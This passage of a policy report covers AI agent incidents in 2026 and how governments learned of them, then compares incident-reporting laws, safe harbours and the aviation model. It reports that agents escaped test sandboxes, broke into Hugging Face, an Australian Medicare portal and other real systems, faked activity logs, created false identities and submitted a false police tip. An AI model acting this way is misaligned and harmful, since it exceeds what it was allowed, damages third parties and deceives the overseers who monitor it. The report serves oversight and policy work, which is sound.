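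Some useful warnings are public, though. Meserole told Congress that the hacking skills of the models released in early 2026 should not have surprised policymakers, because public results had pointed to them for nearly two years. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a difficult software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%. A confidential channel would have added little to that forecast, but officials needed someone to explain why it mattered.

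Confidentiality also disadvantages people outside the channel. A country with no frontier developer and no seat in an alliance may learn of a danger only after it causes harm. Citizens can't tell whether officials ignored a warning that was never made public, and companies can use the need for secrecy to avoid criticism. Publishing findings after a delay can reduce some of these problems. For example, a channel's members could publish each finding once the flaw is fixed, unless an independent reviewer agrees that the details are still dangerous. Because pathogens can't be patched like software, biological findings might stay secret for much longer.

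## How governments learned of the AI agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real computer systems or took other actions that nobody had asked for, mostly during tests. The EU and some American states already had rules on reporting AI incidents. Even so, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of these events only through independent research and announcements by developers, breached companies and government testers. Some affected government bodies found out only days before the public did.

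### The incidents

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for material that would help them pass. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. It said it had told law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

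OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model attacked the systems of real organisations during an exercise that was supposed to be a simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

The UK AI Security Institute had an incident in its own testing in July. KRDO reports that in ten of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent created false identities to get malicious code into a public software project. Most of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

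Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026).

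The best-documented case is Australian. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but the government found no sign that it had accessed personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, and dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives 18 July. This is probably a mistake for 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, also places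 the breach in June.

Anthropic disclosed a group of milder events on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites but does not name the sites. Officials identified two of them. A model had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Another had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police. The tip went to spam and never reached the police, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

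The table lists the cases in the order in which the public heard of them.

| Case | When it happened | Developer noticed | Affected party heard | A government heard | Public heard | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | Found it itself by 16 July; heard from OpenAI on 20 July | US law enforcement by 16 July; EU authorities, date unknown | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
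| First three Anthropic cases | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July for two; the third later | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute test | July | Unknown | Unknown | The institute is a government body; date it noticed unknown | 4 August | The institute |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Press report, confirmed by Meta |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026 | Unknown, but before the press report | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September | Reuters |
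| Fourth Anthropic case | January | August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Press report, confirmed by Google |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Email on 10 September, read on 11 September | The same email; prime minister's office on 19 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Unknown | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic without the name; a State Department official with it |
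| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police and Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the British date, and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic detected the police tip.

### Where the time went

Some sources give only a month, so several of the delays below are ranges.

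| Case | From event to developer noticing | From noticing to telling the affected party | From event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Earliest of the first three Anthropic cases | 85–114 days | 3 days or more | 91–120 days |
| Fourth Anthropic case | 182–242 days | At most 39 days | 221–251 days |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Unknown | Unknown | 4–34 days |
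| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| First visa form | Unknown | Unknown | 131–161 days |
| False police tip | About 65–74 days | About 7–16 days | 83 days |

In most cases with enough dates to compare, the developer took much longer to notice the event than to tell anyone about it. A rule requiring developers to report within three days of discovery would therefore have made little difference in Anthropic's first three cases. It would have brought the Medicare notice forward by at least 26 days, but Australia could still have waited almost two months for it. Faster notification depends first on developers checking their agents' actions soon after they happen.

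OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face but did not fully understand them. On 26 May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led them to a serious compromise of an internal system. They took the system offline and added protections. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. The incident response managers had not grasped what the agents were doing together, and OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

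The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July harmed no outsiders, so it is a fair example of a near miss. If OpenAI had warned other companies that day, Hugging Face would have had six days to prepare. OpenAI sent one warning, on 6 July, to the supplier whose software contained the flaw. Security teams have reported software flaws to suppliers for decades and know whom to contact, but they had no established practice for reporting that an agent had looked for a way out.

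OpenAI reported the Medicare incident in the same way. It wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". The email explained that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read files, and it offered a briefing. But it arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday in an inbox that was checked once a day, and staff began to assess it almost 36 hours later. They started to verify the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

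The Australian government accounted for 14 of the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement, and OpenAI for the other 83. The government's share still matters, because an agent that was doing damage could have done much more in nine days. Australia belongs to the Network and took part in its joint agent tests in 2025, but this did not help the government learn of the breach any sooner.

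### Who found the incidents

Hugging Face was the only affected organisation to discover an agent's activity on its own. Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know about the agents' actions until the developers wrote to them. Hugging Face is a technology company that uses AI to monitor its own systems, and the attack on it involved thousands of separate actions. A hospital or a small business would be less likely to notice an agent that took fewer actions.

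Hugging Face could not tell who had attacked it, or whether the model involved was a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one with no restrictions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI identified itself five days after the first disclosure, when law enforcement had already received a complaint. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say the FBI was alerted before OpenAI noticed anything. For those five days, the authorities knew about the attack but did not know that an American developer was behind it. This might have been dangerous if the victim had been a foreign ministry with reason to suspect a hostile neighbour.

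Developers found most of the other cases by searching old records, and one company's disclosure led to the next. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, found three incidents among 141,006 test runs within a day or so, and urged other developers to review their own runs. It found the fourth only because, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, it came across a set of records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI reviewed "billions" of runs and found the Medicare breach.

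Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion is the best evidence in the record for sharing incident reports quickly. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, Anthropic would have had less reason to look, and its victims might still not know.

Nearly all of these disclosures were voluntary, and the German wiki case shows the weakness of relying on companies to report incidents themselves. OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the site, but the company said nothing publicly until the story appeared. In mid-September, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, and published six reports. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them about events in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

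### Incidents that crossed borders

In at least two cases, the Medicare portal and the German wiki, an American company's agent acted against a target in another country. There may be other such cases. Anthropic has not named the organisations in its four hacking cases, partly to protect them, so a government cannot tell from the reports whether one of its companies was among them. It would have to ask Anthropic or hope that the company came forward.

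However, the border does not seem to have caused most of the delay. Philadelphia's police waited 81 days to hear from a company in their own country, and Australia waited 83. The border did change what the government could do next. An American agency can summon an American developer, whereas Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had to raise the matter with OpenAI's Sam Altman by telephone while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly.

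Australia's experience shows how little a well-informed government could know about these incidents. On 24 July, its cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published advice about the Hugging Face breach and the risks of AI agents. An OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not tell anyone in Australia until almost seven weeks after the advice came out.

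### How far the record can be trusted

The table lists only incidents that someone found and published, and nobody knows how many others there were. A company's number of cases is a poor guide to how safe its agents are, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most cases and have also described the largest reviews. The table includes no Chinese developers, which could mean that their agents behaved well, that they did not look for incidents, or that they did not publish what they found.

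Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would also penalize those that disclose them. Critics can fairly respond that developers deserve little credit for reporting break-ins that their own poor containment allowed, especially when they report them months late.

Most of the dates come from the developers. Independent evidence, including emails tabled in Australia and Hugging Face's account, supports some of them. But outsiders cannot check when Anthropic first saw the visa applications or whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach before 12 August.

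The causes given in early incident reports have proved less reliable than the dates. On 30 July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, after closer study, it withdrew that judgement. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic attributed the error partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Governments that receive an early report should expect the explanation to change and should ask for an update.

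### What Australia did

Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He said both the delay and the way OpenAI had sent the notice were unacceptable. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that he also described the incident in a speech at the UN, and that the agents may have compromised three other government systems. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

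The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. Albanese said an inquiry would look at whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. The case has strengthened the government's plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not particularly sensitive", and it has since been published. He objected that the agent had bypassed a barrier without being asked to, however weak the barrier was. On that view, the breach warranted a prompt warning because of what it revealed about the agent.

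### What the United States did

On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. This was the US government's most forceful demand for incident reports, and it came eleven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the announcement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications case prompted the announcement, which was the task force's first action.

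The task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but it named no penalty for companies that don't report. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. The task force has a 120-day deadline, which would fall in February 2027, and has warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That month, three federal agencies separately issued voluntary guidance on incidents.

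Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency before it published its report. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to tell them. The delay was nearly twelve weeks by the dates in the table, although Anthropic knew about the tip for only the last week or two of that time.

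Understandably, the American and Australian governments both reacted most strongly when an agent reached their own systems, but private companies and foreign agencies need warnings just as much. The American government demands that reports be sent to Washington. Such reports would have reached Canberra in June only if American officials had passed them on.

### What the EU did

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach but gives no date. California officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reports. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations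 of the two companies as soon as that month.

The planned investigations could check the public record, which neither Albanese's telephone call nor the White House's demand has done. If the Commission goes ahead and the AI Act turns out to cover tests of this kind, the Commission can require the companies to hand over internal documents. Its officials could then compare the dates OpenAI and Anthropic have published with the alerts and messages the companies' staff saw at the time.

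## What counts as an AI incident and who must report it

Developers disclosed most of the 2026 agent incidents voluntarily, since few laws clearly required disclosure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report such an incident, and no incident so far that clearly met the definitions in state laws. The EU has a reporting requirement, but it may not cover these incidents.

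The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. The main laws and guidelines differ on which events qualify.

| Text | What counts | Deadline | Who reports, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services (24-hour reports go to any suitable authority) |
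| New York's RAISE Act (binding from 1 January 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office |
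| EU Code of Practice (optional) | The Act's serious incidents, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Signatories, to the AI Office |
| OECD definitions (2024) and common reporting framework (2025) (not binding) | Incident: an AI system leads to harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Hazard: it could plausibly do so | None | Anyone who collects reports and adopts the framework |
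| US guidance (October 2026, voluntary) | Control incidents and control near misses | None that binds | Organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, to affected parties, the government and the public |

The California entries follow the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's 72-hour limit, and an encyclopaedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives the 24-hour one. Illinois will also apply a 72-hour limit and much the same definition from the start of 2027.

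The American agencies' definition is based on what the agent did, whereas most others are based on harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set for the task or for human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. An agent that obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page has followed an instruction, so the agencies would not treat its action as the main cause of a control incident. A control near miss falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

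The agencies separate control incidents, in which an AI system causes the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine outside its permitted range has caused a control incident without hacking anything.

Three of the ten practices in the guidance concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer adds that developers can send reports of incidents and near misses to all three agencies. The agencies also want developers to open a channel for outsiders to report problems. A victim that notices an agent in its systems could then alert the developer that might be able to stop it.

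### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July, OpenAI agents left a closed hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. METR found that agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The wording of SB 53 shows how he could reach that conclusion. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. They had also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the law lists as a possible source of catastrophic risk. But such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the breach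 caused no harm on that scale.

The closest match is the provision on deception. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not the faking of logs, so the exemption does not clearly apply. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether faked logs during a mass break-in demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

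Supporters had promised broader reporting requirements. A 2025 California Senate press release from Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that lawmakers then weakened the hacking provision so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, but the law also does not cover a case in which hundreds of agents attacked another company. The state must review some of the law's definitions by January 2027, but the review covers which models and developers are subject to the law, not which events they must report.

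New York's amended law would probably lead to the same result. The original text might have led to a different one, because it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*).

Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach was a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, because it killed or injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July. It notified the AI Office, but the date is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether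 it met the deadline.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began asking questions. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, although the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. GovAI points out that EU rules did not require an independent investigation after the notification, or require OpenAI to routinely share the lessons with other developers.

The OECD's definition fits the breach more easily, because it sets no minimum for harm to property and Hugging Face had to deal with compromised systems. Anyone who thought the harm too slight to count as an incident could still call the breach a hazard.

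The attack on Hugging Face was clearly a control incident under the US guidance, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack test targets and they attacked a real company. For Hugging Face, it was also a cybersecurity incident. The guidance would probably also class the compromise that OpenAI found inside its own systems on 5 July as a full control incident rather than a near miss, although it harmed no outsiders. The guidance uses "near miss" to mean that the controls nearly failed, whereas in aviation and medicine the term usually means that harm nearly happened. Two governments using different definitions could therefore both count near misses and get totals that can't be compared.

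### What a useful report contains

California's reporting form must cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's form must cover the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer could complete either form truthfully without including any information that would help others prevent a similar incident.

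A victim reading an incident report needs to know when the agent got in, what it accessed or changed, and how to recognise its activity. Another developer needs to know which safeguard failed and how the agent got past it. An official comparing cases needs to know the model version, the agent's task and permissions, who was operating it, and how people discovered the event. The EU Code covers much of this by asking for the chain of events, the harm, the model involved, the developer's response and a root cause analysis. The US guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and write an after-action report.

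Early reports are often wrong, as Anthropic's first explanation of its hacking cases was. The Code therefore has signatories send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. California lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

Even good reports are hard to combine if countries record different things. Anthropic's models sent 20 visa applications in May and August, which could count as one incident, two or 20. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents took unauthorised action in ten runs, and the Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents. If one country counts events, another counts runs and a third counts agents, differences between their totals will mostly reflect their counting rules. Charts over time will also depend on whether countries use the date of an event or the date of its discovery, which were about three months apart in the earliest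 of Anthropic's hacking cases.

Officials usually can't fill in missing fields later. If California's reports don't record whether an agent acted on instructions, nobody can tell from them how many incidents were control incidents as the American agencies define them. There is no common severity scale, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a roundtable of experts in Athens, also found the existing definitions of AI incidents inconsistent and unclear.

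The OECD's common reporting framework is meant to help countries pool incident reports. It has 29 criteria, most of them optional so that countries can adapt it. But two countries could both adopt the framework and still complete few of the same criteria. A shorter list that every country must complete would be more useful for pooling, and each country could still add its own questions.

### GovAI's case for wider reporting

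Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations for American state laws and EU rules:

1. Make developers report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include events that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish which agent, and whose, was responsible.
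5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how they will fix a failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near misses are worth collecting because harmful events are too rare, and come too late, to be the only source of lessons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries. Paper Notes' machine-written summary of the paper gives its figures for hospitals, where fewer than 1% of safety events cause serious injury and 82% cause none. The summary also gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events. The ratio for AI agents may be very different, but OpenAI had three warnings in the seven weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and laws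 that require reports only after death or injury would have captured none of them.

Reporting rules should apply before a model is released and cover its developer's internal use. Most of the known 2026 incidents happened in tests, and developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

The Hugging Face case also supports independent investigation. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, study the breach. It limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They learned a lot about how the agents behaved but much less about what the company knew and when. An authority with legal powers could investigate these matters, but it would need staff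 with enough expertise to understand the answers, and companies might consult their lawyers before talking to it.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) bases reporting on developers' own claims about their models instead of a list of harms set in advance. Each developer would write a "national security case" for a model before deploying it, and would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in the case. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not leave a test environment, it would have had to report the first escape. But a model still in testing might not have a case yet, and a developer could reduce what it must report by making fewer or vaguer claims.

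None of this helps if the people who see an incident have no duty to report it. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and the public learned of it almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment. California requires only the developer to report, and the deadline runs from when the developer finds out. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, worry about a larger gap. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Frontier developers would not necessarily see such an attack, so reports would have to come from victims, security companies and the people who deploy agents. California lets members of the public submit reports, but most would have trouble recognising an AI agent.

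### The aviation model

A candid incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew beforehand. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies therefore have a reason to write cautious reports or not to report at all.

American aviation had this problem in 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1975 the aviation regulator, the FAA, asked NASA to run a confidential system for passing on such warnings, which opened in 1976.

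Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA may not use a report against the person who sent it unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other recorded violation from the previous five years.

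In July 2026, a similar system might have relayed OpenAI's early warning beyond its software supplier to Hugging Face in time. The comparison is weaker in other ways. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one a report described. Pilots report their own mistakes and share the danger with their passengers, while a developer reports as a company, with shareholders and lawyers, and its mistakes may harm strangers. Airliners of one type also stay in service for decades, so a lesson remains useful, but developers replace their models within months.

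Aviation safety relies partly on confidential reports, but airlines must also report accidents, and an independent board investigates them. Voluntary AI incident reporting without compulsory reports and investigations would copy only the easier part of the aviation system. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports, all sent to an independent body.

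Individual employees might be more comparable to pilots than companies are. The OpenAI employees who knew for weeks that agents were targeting a German wiki could have reported it through a confidential channel without waiting for their employer's approval.

### Safe harbours

The case for a safe harbour depends partly on how likely a developer is to be caught if it stays silent. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $5 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that outsiders have a one in ten chance of discovering an unreported incident. If they discover it, the developer pays the same $5 million plus a penalty for hiding it. A developer that cares only about money will report if 0.1 × ($5 million + penalty) is more than $5 million, so the penalty has to exceed $45 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $1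 million, a penalty above $5 million is enough. If outsiders also discover half of all hidden incidents, the developer will report even without a penalty.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a safe harbour works best together with penalties for concealment and a better chance of discovery. Only one known victim in the 2026 cases noticed an agent without help. Legal protection alone may achieve little, as it did in the US scheme for sharing signs of cyberattacks.

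Critics object that safe harbours protect negligent companies. A company could run agents with poor containment, report each break-in and avoid paying for the damage. The objection is stronger for AI than for aviation, because the law already does little to hold AI developers responsible. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own.

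How far the objection applies depends on whether the safe harbour protects only the report or the incident itself. Under a narrow rule, a regulator can't use the report as evidence, but it can still act on facts it finds elsewhere, and victims can still sue. This can encourage candour without excusing poor containment. In the Medicare breach, a narrow rule would have protected the contents of OpenAI's email and left Australia free to rely on its own server logs, while a broad rule might have protected the company from any penalty for the break-in. Governments could also exclude deliberate or grossly careless conduct, repeated failures and late reports, much as aviation does.

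*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports safe harbours and suggests a deposit. Developers would pay money before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith, which would give them something to lose by staying silent. However, a safe harbour in one country does not bind regulators elsewhere, so a developer that reports candidly in the US may still worry about how EU regulators would use the same facts.

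### Too many reports

Wider definitions and legal protection would both produce more reports for someone to read. If the hospital ratio held for AI, ten harmful incidents a year would come with 3,000 near misses. Automated monitoring could add many more. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would have produced about 4,800 false alarms.

Rules for reporting AI incidents could lead companies to report too much, as Europe's data protection law did. A few months after that law took effect in 2018, the British regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its line for reporting data breaches, and about a third concerned events that did not need reporting. Companies facing large fines had decided that it was safer to report everything.

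From January 2027, a developer could also have to report the same serious incident separately to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days. The burden would be heaviest for small developers, since California's reporting duty applies to any developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue.

Sorting reports by urgency would reduce the burden. Developers could report incidents that threaten other people within hours or days, and report near misses monthly or quarterly in a standard electronic format. American states could also accept each other's forms. California and New York can already let developers meet a federal reporting standard instead of their own, according to AGORA's text and Davis Polk. California may approve federal guidance that is at least as strict as its own rules. Even voluntary guidance could then become binding on developers that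 opt for it, because falling short of it would break state law.

### The White House process

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, could write a federal standard of this kind. On 9 October it demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. It adopted a charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. The reporting system that Emil Michael is designing should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan. The planned scope is wider than control incidents because it includes jailbreaks, in which a person makes the model misbehave. Participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

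By November the task force had moved from threats to incentives. At a White House meeting on 12 November, its officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. An anonymous official said the standards for taking action after a cyber incident might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information (金融界, *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件*, 2026). Michael discussed continuing work with AI companies on standard reporting procedures (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). Participants also considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

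On 3 December the task force and the companies that signed the September accord agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Neither account gives a date for the reporting system or describes a finished form or definition.

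A presidential memo dated 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting of cyber threats and to propose ways of easing liability. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, writes that a company could be protected from legal exposure arising from the incident it reports, which would make the protection a broad safe harbour. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that four days before the memo, the Department of Justice issued guidance in which it promised to prosecute AI misconduct and said it expects firms to detect and fix problems quickly. A company lawyer who read both documents might still advise a client to wait to report until agencies write the protection into their rules.

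The task force also has to decide who will receive the reports. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, could receive them, as NASA does in aviation, because it isn't a regulator. But its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). Developers might hesitate to describe their failures to a centre so close to politics, and foreign governments might wonder what it would leave out.

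## Warning other governments, including the US–China channel

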